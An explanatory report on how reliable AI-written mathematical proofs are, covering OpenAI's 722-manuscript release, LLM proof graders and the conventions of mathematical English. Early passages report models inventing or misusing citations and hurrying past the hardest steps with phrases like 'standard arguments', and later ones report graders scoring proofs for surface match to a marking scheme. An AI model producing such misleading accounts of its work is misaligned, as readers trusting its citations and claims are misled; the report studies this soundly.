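False citations are a serious risk in informal proofs because a reader who trusts a citation won't check the step it supports. Referees found citations that were wrong, irrelevant or invented in six of ChatGPT-5.5 Pro's ten solutions and in two of ProofCouncil's nine. They also noticed that models tended to explain the routine parts in great detail and hurry through the hardest ones, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". The amount of detail in a proof is therefore a poor guide to whether its hardest parts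 are correct.

Several First Proof problems also require the solver to decide whether a statement is true, unlike olympiad problems worded "prove that". The statement in the first June problem is true, but Princeton's system, Momus, set out to disprove it and spent most of its solution verifying a condition it didn't need. Technical faults had corrupted part of Momus's run, so this example may not be typical.

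Other solutions were correct but borrowed heavily from published work. Problem 2 was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already published. Three systems solved it by translating his earlier proof, and two of them reused his paper's labels without citing it. Problem 5, about an equation with random noise, had taken its contributors four or five weeks to solve. One system found a valid approach that differed from theirs and impressed the referees.

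### Problems nobody has solved

The First Proof problems all have a known proof of limited length. Open problems have no such guarantee, and AI systems do much worse on them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other systems solved none.

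The same model proved seven of First Proof's ten problems for $36. Bloom picked the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and the systems had to prove them in Lean, so the two scores don't measure the same ability.

An earlier and larger trial had similar results. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports an agent that resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (9%). Lean's kernel checked the proofs, so a wrong proof could be counted as a success only if the problem was misstated in Lean. A system like this can solve very few problems while almost all the proofs it reports are correct.

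Even this calculation can't be done for most announcements of solved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom call them "a numerator without a denominator", because companies announce their successes but not their failed attempts.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and said it had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The manuscripts form 372 families, each about one problem or a group of closely related results, in fields from number theory to computer science.

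If every family counts as a success, the success rate is 372/4,000, or about 9%. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI describes only 63% of the 372 as fully solved. OpenAI lists solutions to special cases for another 27%. Counting only the full solutions gives about 234 out of 4,000, or 6%.

Precision could still be high, because OpenAI published only the results it selected. Suppose 90% of the 234 full solutions, about 211, are right. The success rate would then be 5.3% and the precision 90%. If OpenAI had published an attempt at all 4,000 problems and only the same 211 were right, both would be 5.3%.

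The actual precision is unknown. OpenAI counted Lean versions of 300 main results from the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which cites The Verge. The other 419 or so had no such check. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

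### One sign error, three withdrawals

The first serious problem came to light within a day of the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 October that one manuscript contained a sign error that invalidated its argument. Two others used a construction that depended on it, so OpenAI withdrew all three. One of the three was about Weil classes, objects in algebraic geometry that serve as a test case for the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem.

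A sign error is an ordinary mistake, and DeepSeek-R1 made nearly the same one in its proof of the inequality about a, b and c. In this case, however, later results depended on the faulty result.

Other manuscripts in the release depend on each other too. The 62-page solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three manuscripts independently had a 5% chance of a fatal error, the chance that all three were sound would be 0.95³, or about 86%. Checking only the 62-page manuscript would still leave about a 10% chance of a fatal error in the other two.

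Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts by 10 October. They consider such repairs normal for new mathematics, and a repair doesn't mean that the main theorem was false. They say nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems, though someone outside OpenAI had rerun the Lean check on a result about the Riemann zeta function.

### Why 0.7% is not an error rate

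Of the about 422 manuscripts without a Lean version, three were withdrawn, or 0.7%. That would be the error rate only if experts had found every fatal mistake in all 422, which nobody could have done in four days. *Scientific American* notes that refereeing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more.

The table shows how the estimate changes with the share of manuscripts that had a careful reader, assuming that those manuscripts were typical and that their readers caught every fatal error.

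| Share read closely | Manuscripts read | Estimated share with fatal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 422 | 0.7% |
| 25% | about 106 | 2.8% |
| 10% | about 42 | 7% |
| 5% | about 21 | 14% |

Nobody has published the share, so these figures are only illustrations, and their assumptions are doubtful. Readers probably started with the most famous problems, whose proofs may be better or worse than the rest. Referees also miss errors, which would make the true rate higher. The estimate also depends on a single discovery, because one mistake caused all three withdrawals.

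The known facts set limits on the precision of the whole release. If the 300 results with Lean versions are right and each belongs to a different manuscript, at least 300 of the 722 manuscripts (42%) are right. At most 719 (99.6%) are right. That range is too wide to be much help to someone deciding whether to rely on a particular unchecked proof.

### Proving a result again

Mathematicians can also test a theorem by finding their own proof of it, which is most worthwhile when the result is important. One important result in the release concerns how fast a computer can multiply two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ operations. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many experts expected it to reach 2 eventually. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a manuscript that lowers it to at most 9/4, or 2.25.

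A new proof is stronger evidence that a theorem is true than another reading of the original proof, because it may not repeat the original's mistakes. The original manuscript could still have flaws, however. The new proof is also weak evidence about the rest of the release, since researchers are most likely to re-prove the results they care about.

### Human proofs have errors too

Published mathematics by humans also contains errors. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which are somewhat like prime numbers in arithmetic. Its proof, by many mathematicians, takes up about 15,000 pages. The group theorist Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but the part about one class of groups, the quasithin groups, had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it only in 2004, with about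 1,200 pages of new argument in *The Classification of Quasithin Groups*, and the classification itself did not have to change.

So an error in a long proof doesn't mean the theorem is false, and it would be unfair to expect models to make none. But comparing the raw number of errors in the two records would make the models look more reliable than the evidence supports. Specialists had about two decades to find and repair the gap in the classification, while the three withdrawals from OpenAI's release come from its first few days.

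Models also make different kinds of mistakes from human mathematicians. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, complained after the February pilot that models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial error in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, said some of the errors were ones no human who understood the terminology would make. An experienced referee knows where a human author is likely to make mistakes, but that knowledge is less useful for checking a model's proof.

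The number of proofs to check is growing quickly. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's release alone contains apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as most important.

Abouzaid called the difficulty of checking a main finding of the June round, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*. Thirty referees spent two days grading that round's 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each, or about one and a half days of work per solution. At the same rate, the 419 manuscripts without Lean versions would take about 645 days of expert work. The total would be higher if many of them are as long as the 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem.

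## Can language models tell a correct proof in prose from a wrong one?

Language models can tell most correct proofs from wrong ones, but they pass too many wrong proofs to replace expert readers. In a large test on university mathematics, even the strongest model passed 38% of the proofs that experts failed. Models grade better with a reference solution, which nobody has for an open problem. They are already useful for picking the best of several attempts and for training better proof-writing models. The models in these studies mostly date from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may grade better.

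### What a grader receives and returns

A proof grader is a language model instructed to judge a proof. It always receives the problem and the proof. It may also receive a reference solution, which is a correct proof of the same result, and a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points. The scheme for one problem from the 2025 USAMO gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three later steps. A proof that stops after the first of those three steps earns at most 3 points out of 7.

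The grader usually writes a short report that ends with a verdict. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes several sets of instructions. One tells the model to read from the beginning, stop at the first incorrect step, quote it, and answer "correct" or "incorrect". Another tells the model to act as an IMO official and lists grounds for rejection, such as missing cases or a proof of a different statement. Other graders return a score from 0 to 7.

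Researchers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of experts on the same proofs. Suppose experts give three proofs 7, 2 and 0 points and the grader gives them 6, 2 and 3. The scores differ by 1, 0 and 3 points, or 1.33 on average, and the grader's scores are on average 0.67 points too high. When the verdicts are only pass or fail, researchers count the wrong proofs that the grader passes and the correct ones that it fails.

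### ProofBench and ProofGrader

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built a test called ProofBench from 145 problems used in six contests between 2022 and 2025. Three models each wrote one proof per problem, for a total of 435. Five people with olympiad or Putnam experience scored the proofs from 0 to 7. When more than one of them scored the same proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

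The team then tested different graders. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the information it was given. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model overall.

| What o3 received besides the problem and proof | Average difference from experts (points) | Average over-scoring (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
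| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

Without either aid, o3 especially overrated bad proofs, scoring those worth 0 to 2 points about 1.7 points too high. Ma and colleagues think a grader without these aids struggles to judge how much progress an attempt has made.

Their final design, ProofGrader, gives o3 both aids, runs it five times and takes the median score. This lowered the average difference from the experts' scores to 0.93 points, and 78% of ProofGrader's scores were within a point of the experts'. ProofGrader and the experts used the same marking schemes, which may account for some of this agreement. When the team gave o3 newly generated schemes instead, its scores differed more from the experts'.

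ProofGrader sometimes rewarded a proof for following the structure of the marking scheme even though the proof's central claim was false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps. At other times it was too strict, penalising good proofs for leaving out tiny justifications or deducting points twice for one flaw.

A grader can also be much better at ranking models than at judging individual proofs. Luong and colleagues built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and used it to score 14 models on the two halves of IMO-ProofBench. Its average scores for the models had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with the human averages, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They also asked models to sort 1,000 proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution or marking scheme. The best model, o3, chose the right category only 54% of the time.

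The gap comes partly from the missing aids and partly from averaging. If a grader gives half the proofs two points too many and the other half two points too few, its average is right even though every individual score is wrong. A benchmark can therefore rely on a grader that would be of little use to someone checking one proof.

### Picking the best of 16 proofs

In best-of-n selection, a model produces n attempts at a problem and a grader keeps the one it scores highest. Ma and colleagues tested the grader ProofGrader this way. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and three experts scored all 464. The proofs that ProofGrader picked averaged 4.14 points out of 7, while those picked by a simple grader that only answered "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48. Always picking the proof with the highest human score would have averaged 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78%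 of the gap between 2.48 and 4.62.

The simple grader did badly partly because it produced ties. If it accepts five of the 16 proofs, it can't choose among them, and if it rejects all 16, it can't identify the one closest to being correct. A score from 0 to 7 records these differences in quality.

Choosing the proof with the highest ProofGrader score out of 16 also selected better proofs than comparing them in pairs, whether in a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons, or by comparing every pair, which takes 120.

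These results don't carry over directly to open problems, because ProofGrader had a reference solution and a marking scheme for every problem. When o3 had neither, it picked considerably worse proofs. Selection is also limited by the quality of the attempts. Even picking the best of the 16 attempts every time averaged only 4.62, so for some problems none of them was complete.

Shao and colleagues tested whether DeepSeekMath-V2 could pick out its best proofs without a reference solution. The model made 32 separate attempts at each of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO Shortlist and scored them itself. The proofs it scored highest were clearly better than its average proof. However, the team's own grader measured the improvement, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with human scores.

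### University proofs

QEDBench, the set of 272 university problems described earlier, also tested seven models as graders. The experts had passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% overall and 74.8% of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest of the seven, passed 74.1% overall and 38.0% of those the experts had failed.

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate, 72.2%, was the closest to the experts', partly because its mistakes cancelled out. Out of every 1,000 proofs, the experts would pass 677 and fail 323. DeepSeek-V3 would fail about 83 of the 677 and pass about 128 of the 323, so it would pass 722 in total. Its pass rate would be only 4.5 percentage points higher than the experts', even though it would disagree with them on about 211 proofs.

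The graders' bias also depended on the field. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max were most lenient in combinatorics, where they scored proofs 0.36 and 0.30 too high, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. Strictness was especially important there because combinatorics was one of the fields where models wrote the most wrong proofs. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs about 0.15 too low, apparently because they penalised them for omitting standard steps that the experts were willing to fill in.

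Llama and Qwen tended to give slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, while GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Changing the instructions made little difference. Telling GPT-5.2 Pro to penalise advanced theorems used without proof changed the correlation between its scores and the experts' from 0.69 to 0.67.

Experts don't always agree on university proofs either. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graduate graph theory, agreement between two experts fell from 0.77 to 0.48 when models wrote out their reasoning step by step. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A grader is unlikely to match experts more closely than they match each other.

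### Wrong proofs written to look right

Most tests use whatever mistakes models happen to make, but in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems. Each error was meant to lower the score by a certain number of points, and the most common were logical gaps and misapplied theorems. The resulting set had 48 proofs, including a few left correct. Two experts scored the proofs separately and then discussed them.

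The study compared 20 models with the experts using a measure of agreement in which missing the expert score by two points counts four times as much as missing it by one. As in *GTBench*, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70 when given a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them.

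The marking scheme sometimes led a grader to give a wrong proof more points. One proof with a planted error concluded that Bob wins the game in Problem 3, which Alice can always win, and the experts gave it 0. Qwen3-8B, a small model, gave it an average of 0.85 points without the marking scheme and 5.75 with it. The model correctly identified the proof's argument about a network of cities as invalid when it graded without the scheme, but with the scheme it awarded points for several steps of that argument because they matched items in it.

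Larger models had a milder version of this problem. Across the 14 models that graded the proofs both ways, scores were about 1.5 points too high with the scheme and 0.5 points too low without it. In ProofBench, by contrast, graders were most generous when they had no aids. The difference may come from the kind of proofs being graded. A correct solution with one planted error still looks like the reference solution, so it meets most of the scheme's criteria, whereas a model's failed attempt often looks nothing like the reference.

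Ospanov and colleagues also tested a grading method in which the model writes a case for each score from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judges how fair the cases are, spending more time on the promising ones. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.46 to 0.63. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it did not improve on the best simpler method, and agreement stayed at 0.66. The method requires a reference solution.

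With only six problems and 48 proofs, the study can't rank the models precisely. But its proofs are a good stand-in for the most dangerous flawed proofs in research, which have one wrong step in an otherwise correct argument.

### Why a 90% accurate grader can be mostly wrong

How far to trust a grader's approval also depends on what share of the proofs it reads are correct. Suppose a grader reads 1,000 proofs, passing 90% of the correct ones and failing 90% of the wrong ones.

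- If 30% are correct, it passes 270 of the 300 correct proofs and 70 of the 700 wrong ones. Its precision is 270/340, or 79%.
- If 5% are correct, it passes 45 of the 50 correct proofs and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Its precision is 45/140, or 32%.

The grader is equally good in both cases, but in the second, two out of three of the proofs it approves are wrong. In general, if a share b of the proofs is correct, and the grader passes a share t of the correct proofs and a share f of the wrong ones, then

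precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

The next table applies this formula to two of the graders from QEDBench. Their overall pass rates imply how many correct proofs they passed.

| Grader | Correct proofs passed | Wrong proofs passed | Precision if 30% are correct | Precision if 5% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 10% | 79% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91% | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 75% | 36% | 6% |

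A 5% rate of correct proofs is realistic for open problems, since GPT-6 Astra solved only two of 68 in *FrontierMath Erdős*. At that rate, a grader that passes 90% of correct proofs can pass only about one in 190 wrong ones if 90% of the proofs it passes are to be correct.

The calculation assumes that a grader's error rates stay the same across sets of proofs, but they often don't. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) ran the same panel of three models, deciding by majority vote, on two sets of olympiad proofs. Experts had passed 34% of the proofs in the first set and 22% in the second. The formula predicts lower precision on the second set, but precision rose from 74% to 79%. The panel passed about 16% of the wrong proofs in the first set and only 6% in the second, presumably because the errors in the second were easier to spot. A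 grader could pass a larger share of wrong proofs on research problems, where errors can be harder to see.

### Training a proof-writer and its grader together

Checking each proof many times can reduce the number of wrong proofs that pass. Suppose a single check has a 20% chance of catching a particular flaw. Eight independent checks would catch it 83% of the time, and 64 would almost never miss it. But false alarms also add up. If each check wrongly rejected 5% of correct proofs, only about 4% of correct proofs would survive all 64. Repeated checking therefore needs a grader that rarely rejects correct proofs.

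The first version of the grader in DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025) had this problem. Shao and colleagues trained it to predict experts' scores, but the reward did not depend on its reasons. For example, the faulty proof that an odd number has an odd square leaves out the term 4k. A grader could correctly score it 0 for an irrelevant reason, such as that k might be negative, and still receive the full reward.

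The team dealt with this by training a grader of the grader, called a meta-verifier. The full training went as follows:

1. The grader learns to predict experts' scores. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, so a score of 0.5 for a worthless proof earns 0.5.
2. Experts score the grader's reports for whether the faults exist and justify the score. The meta-verifier learns to predict these marks.
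3. The grader trains again, with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark. A correct score with an invented fault now earns nothing.
4. The proof-writer trains with the grader's scores as its reward, along with the reward for honest self-assessment described earlier.
5. The improved proof-writer produces harder cases for the grader, and the cycle starts again.

In the third step, the meta-verifier's average rating of the quality of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1 on proofs set aside for testing. The grader predicted scores as accurately as before.

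Each cycle needs new labelled proofs, which experts would take longer and longer to provide. In the last two rounds, computers did all the labelling. The grader wrote several reports on each proof, and the meta-verifier checked every fault they mentioned. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it found no genuine fault in any report, the proof counted as correct. The team discarded unclear cases, though it could also pass them to experts.

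This works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. But if the grader misses a flaw, the proof gets a perfect label, and the next grader is trained to accept it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but spot checks can miss rare flaws.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then used reports of their faults to revise the best proofs, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Expert graders found that it solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems. On the 2024 Putnam, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had all passed 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

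Several later systems use similar methods. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, as Moshkov and colleagues describe it, has separate parts that write, check and revise a proof. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) adapts DeepSeek's search so that other models can use it without new training. The grader in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) is a closer successor. It was also trained with a meta-verifier, and it accepts a proof only if all eight separate checks pass. It scored 82.1 out of 100 on a measure that balances wrongly accepted against wrongly rejected cases, well above GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting.

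### Do several graders catch more than one?

Checking a proof 64 times with one model does not give 64 independent checks, because if the model can't detect a certain flaw, it will miss it every time. Using different models should help, but they are trained on much of the same text and may miss the same flaws. When both aids were available to the graders in the October 2026 study, the average correlation was 0.64 between two models' scores and 0.50 between a model's scores and the experts'. The models' scores therefore differed from the experts' in some of the same ways.

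Grayzel's experiment gives a way to estimate how much blind spots overlap. Three inexpensive models graded 1,000 olympiad proofs, each with a reference solution, and experts had failed 659 of them. The results imply that DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed about 63 of these wrong proofs, GPT-OSS-120B about 120, and Gemma-4-31B 183. If the models had made their mistakes independently, all three would have passed the same wrong proof only

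659 × (63/659) × (120/659) × (183/659) ≈ 3 times.

They did so 45 times.

Not all 45 were necessarily shared blind spots. Experts had given 32 of them 4 or 5 points out of 7, but the models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round a nearly complete proof up to a pass or down to 0 or 1. The other 13 are still about four times as many as we would expect if the models erred independently. Some wrong proofs are harder for everyone, which has the same effect as a shared blind spot.

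The panel still helped when all three models had to agree. Its precision was then 85.5%, compared with 81.5% for its most precise member, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it passed only 78% of the correct proofs. Majority voting passed 91% of them, but its precision was 74%, lower than that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone. On ProofBench, requiring agreement raised precision to 89%, but the panel passed only 59% of the correct proofs.

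Much of the panel's benefit may come from strictness rather than from using different models. On a sample of 200 proofs, a single run of GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts' pass or fail verdicts 85% of the time on average. Requiring it to pass a proof three times in a row raised agreement to 89%, close to the panel's 90%. On the full set, dropping Gemma from the panel changed the verdict on only one proof, because Gemma passed almost everything that the other two passed.

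Even with the strict panel, only about 37% of accepted proofs would be correct if 5% of all the proofs were correct and the panel's error rates stayed the same. That estimate is probably too high for open problems, because the panel had a reference solution for every proof it graded.

Evidence is mixed on whether models also favour their own proofs or those of related models. In ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high but was almost exactly right on average about o3's, while o3 scored its own slightly too low. QEDBench found almost no such preference after allowing for proof quality and grader strictness. The larger danger seems to be a plausible mistake that every model misses, because a panel of models can then unanimously approve a wrong proof.

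## How rule-bound is the English of mathematical proofs?

Mathematical English is the restricted English, mixed with symbols, in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs. It has strict conventions for introducing objects, making assumptions and defining words, but hardly any for how much of the reasoning a writer must include, and an error can easily go unnoticed in the steps left out.

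### Words with fixed jobs

Writers use "let" to introduce an object. "Let n be an odd integer" gives the reader a number to reason about and one fact about it. The object always belongs to some kind. *The design of mathematical language* (Avigad, 2023) points out that nobody would expect a theorem to begin "let p and q be things". The object also has to exist. *A Handbook of Mathematical Discourse* (Wells, 2002) gives the example of a proof meant to cover every positive integer n that opens with "Let p be a prime divisor of n." The proof overlooks the case where n is 1, which has no prime divisors.

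"Suppose" opens an assumption that the writer must later close. For example, here is a proof that if the square of an integer n is even, then n is even:

> Suppose n is odd. Then n² is odd. But n² is even, a contradiction. Hence n is even.

The second sentence depends on the assumption that n is odd. "Hence n is even" ends that assumption, and after that the writer can't use it or anything derived from it. English has no closing bracket to mark where an assumption ends, so the reader has to work it out from words like "contradiction" and "hence".

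"It suffices to show" replaces the goal with a new one, which must imply the original. For example, to prove that 6 divides n³ − n, it suffices to show that 2 and 3 both divide it. Showing that a number is even doesn't suffice to prove that 4 divides it, because 6 is even but not divisible by 4.

"Without loss of generality" shortens a proof by cases. To prove that the larger of x and y plus the smaller equals x + y, we can write "Without loss of generality, x ≥ y". Then the larger is x, the smaller is y, and the claim is obvious. The other case is the same with the letters swapped, so we don't write it out. This works only if swapping the letters leaves the claim unchanged. Otherwise we could prove that x − y is never negative by assuming, without loss of generality, that x ≥ y.

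Defined words mean exactly what their definitions state. For example, a nonzero integer m divides n if there is an integer q with n = qm. So 5 divides 0, odd as that sounds, because 0 = 0·5. The "if" in a definition means "if and only if", unlike the "if" in a theorem. Many fields give ordinary words technical meanings, like "strike" in baseball, but according to the online guide *Mathematical English*, mathematics may be the only one that also changes the meanings of logical words. For instance, "If 4 divides n, then n is even" counts as true when n is 3, although 4 doesn't divide 3.

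### One proof, phrase by phrase

Another online guide, *More About the Languages of Math*, annotates a short proof to show how each phrase changes what the reader knows. The table does the same for a version with different letters. The theorem is that if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c.

| Phrase | What changes | What the writer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Let a, b and c be integers, with a and b nonzero. | The reader has three integers. | |
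| Suppose a divides b and b divides c. | The reader has two assumptions. | They last until the end of the proof. |
| Then there are integers r and s with b = ra and c = sb. | The reader has two more integers. | This is the definition of "divides", used twice. |
| So c = sra. | The reader has a new fact. | It comes from putting ra in place of b. |
| Let t = sr. | The product has a name. | t is an integer because r and s are. |
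| Then c = ta, so a divides c. | The proof reaches its goal. | This uses the definition of "divides" again. |

"Let" introduces integers that could have almost any value in the first row and names a particular number in the fifth. A letter's meaning depends on where it appears, because each phrase can add a condition. According to the guide, such changes in meaning are rare in everyday speech, except in games such as cards, where the meaning of "trumps" changes from time to time.

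A reader can check the table from top to bottom because the reason for each claim comes before or with the claim. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013), which describes a program that writes simple proofs in English, attributes this order to the way mathematicians verify one sentence at a time, without expecting a later sentence to supply the justification. In harder proofs, writers often state a fact first and prove it afterwards, but they usually signal this with a phrase such as "We claim".

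### No tense, and a "can" that means "there is"

Avigad notes that mathematical language has no subtle variations of tense, aspect or modality (the grammar of possibility and necessity) and generally doesn't use counterfactuals. A theorem about primes is always true, so its tense carries no information. Even a proof by contradiction, which reasons from something impossible, can use the plain present ("Suppose n is odd. Then n² is odd.") instead of the counterfactual ("If n were odd, n² would be odd.").

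Mathematical statements don't depend on what anyone knows or believes, so equals can always replace equals. Replacing 8 with 2³ never makes a true mathematical statement false. Substitution can fail in statements about what someone knows, because a child can know that 8 is even without knowing that the atomic number of oxygen is even, although oxygen's atomic number is 8.

Modal words do appear in mathematics, though. In *Modality in mathematics*, Hodges searched the definitions, theorems, exercises and similar items in 400 pages of three textbooks and found 140 modal expressions. "Can" occurred 83 times, "would" once and "should" never. For example, one theorem states that any integral domain (a number system resembling the integers) can be embedded in a field (one that also allows division), which means only that an embedding exists. Hodges concludes that such words add nothing to the mathematical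 content, but a reader still has to translate them into non-modal terms.

### Counting the patterns

In *ProofLang*, Hammer, Noda and Stone extracted 3.7 million proofs from papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 1992 and April 2020. The proofs contain 558 million words in 38.9 million sentences, about ten sentences per proof. To expose the wording, they replaced every formula with the placeholder MATH, so "Let n be even" becomes "Let MATH be even".

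The sentence "Let MATH." occurs 315,000 times and "Then MATH." 185,000 times, together about 1.3% of all sentences. Longer sentences rarely repeat exactly, partly because stock phrases come in several versions. "Without loss of generality we may assume that MATH" occurs about 4,000 times, and four variants add another 7,500. The placeholder MATH makes proofs look more uniform than they are, because it can stand for a noun, such as n, or a whole clause, such as n > 1.

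The grammar of proofs differs from that of newspapers. A standard program for labelling parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, read "Suppose MATH" (where MATH stands for a mathematical expression) as a name, like "John Smith" in "John Smith is tall". Hammer and colleagues added five hand-labelled imperative sentences for each of 50 common verbs to its training data, and it then labelled such sentences significantly better.

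In *The Language of Proofs*, Tanswell and Inglis (2022) counted instructions in the mathematics papers posted on arXiv in the first four months of 2009. The papers contain about 31 million words, of which 5 million are in proofs. They searched for 24 verbs that are almost always instructions when capitalized. The table gives the five most common.

| Verb | Per million words in proofs | Per million words elsewhere | Share of files with proofs that use it there |
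|---|---|---|---|
| Let | 4,523 | 4,035 | 82% |
| Suppose | 944 | 512 | 38% |
| Note | 929 | 681 | 46% |
| Consider | 570 | 314 | 36% |
| Assume | 556 | 339 | 33% |
| All 24 verbs | 9,406 | 6,854 | |

The search found about one instruction for every 106 words of proof. The true rate is higher, because the search missed phrases such as "Now let". In one proof that Tanswell and Inglis read closely, the search would have found five of the eight direct instructions.

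"Let" accounts for almost half of the instructions counted, and thirteen verbs account for nearly 99%. Tanswell and Inglis still reject the idea that mathematicians use a closed list of verbs, because they also found instructions such as "Factor" and "Integrate", though these are rare. Another 23 verbs, suggested by the scholar Brian Rotman, together appeared only 28 times per million words.

The two collections agree where they can be compared. In both, "Suppose" begins a sentence about 1.7 times as often as "Assume". But both draw on arXiv, so they are not independent.

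### Instructions are neither true nor false

Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier entries. "Let n be an odd integer" doesn't belong on such a list, because it is neither true nor false and doesn't follow from anything. Tanswell and Inglis instead compare a proof to a recipe. The writer has carried out some mathematical actions and tells the reader how to repeat them, and the reader comes to know the theorem by carrying them out.

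Their counts are good evidence about how mathematicians write, but weaker evidence against the list as an account of what makes a proof correct, because many instructions have a logical equivalent. In the Lean proof about odd squares, "Let n be an odd integer" became an integer n and an assumption about it. "Choose a prime p greater than n" relies on the statement that such a prime exists. Even Lean proofs contain commands, such as `obtain` and `use`.

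Other instructions, such as "Note", "Recall" and "Observe", direct the reader's attention. These three make up about 15% of the instructions in the count. "Note that n² is odd" makes the same claim as "n² is odd", but Avigad thinks such instructions still matter, because a reader who notes a fact keeps it ready for a later step, often one where the writer won't mention it again. Traditional logic represents the results of acts like noting, choosing or identifying, but not the acts themselves.

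### New words and typed symbols

*Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) calls the linguist Mohan Ganesalingam's work the most significant linguistic study of mathematical language to date. In *The Language of Mathematics* (2013), Ganesalingam sets out to analyse both the words and the symbols. He starts from the fact that mathematicians extend their vocabulary as they write by defining new terms, which he considers the most important difference from ordinary language.

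For example, call an integer *snug* if the integers on either side of it are both prime. Then 6 is snug, and 6 divides every snug number greater than 4. A reader who has just learned the word can understand that claim and try to prove it. According to Aberdein's review of the book, Ganesalingam therefore refused to build any mathematics into his system in advance. The system has to get all its mathematical content from the text.

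Symbols raise a different problem, because how to read them depends on their type, the kind of object each one stands for. If a is a number, a(b + c) is a product and equals ab + ac. If a is a function, a(b + c) is the value of a at b + c, which may not equal a(b) + a(c). For example, when a(x) = x², a(1 + 2) is 9 but a(1) + a(2) is 5. The reader has to remember how the writer introduced a to know which reading is meant. This is one reason it matters that writers state the kind of object when they introduce a symbol with "let".

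Ganesalingam concludes that a reader can resolve ambiguities in mathematics only by knowing the types of the objects. Hamman (2016), in another review of the book, remarks that mathematical statements are hopelessly ambiguous to a linguist because one string of symbols can have many meanings, even though mathematicians pride themselves on avoiding ambiguity.

Ganesalingam limits his analysis to what he calls the formal mode, the sentences in careful textbooks that only assert things about mathematical objects and facts. Tanswell and Inglis object that this definition excludes instructions, so his analysis can't show that mathematical language consists only of assertions. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, since Aberdein reports that Ganesalingam also draws attention to the open introduction of variables and assumptions, which is what "let" and "suppose" do.

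### Where the rules run out

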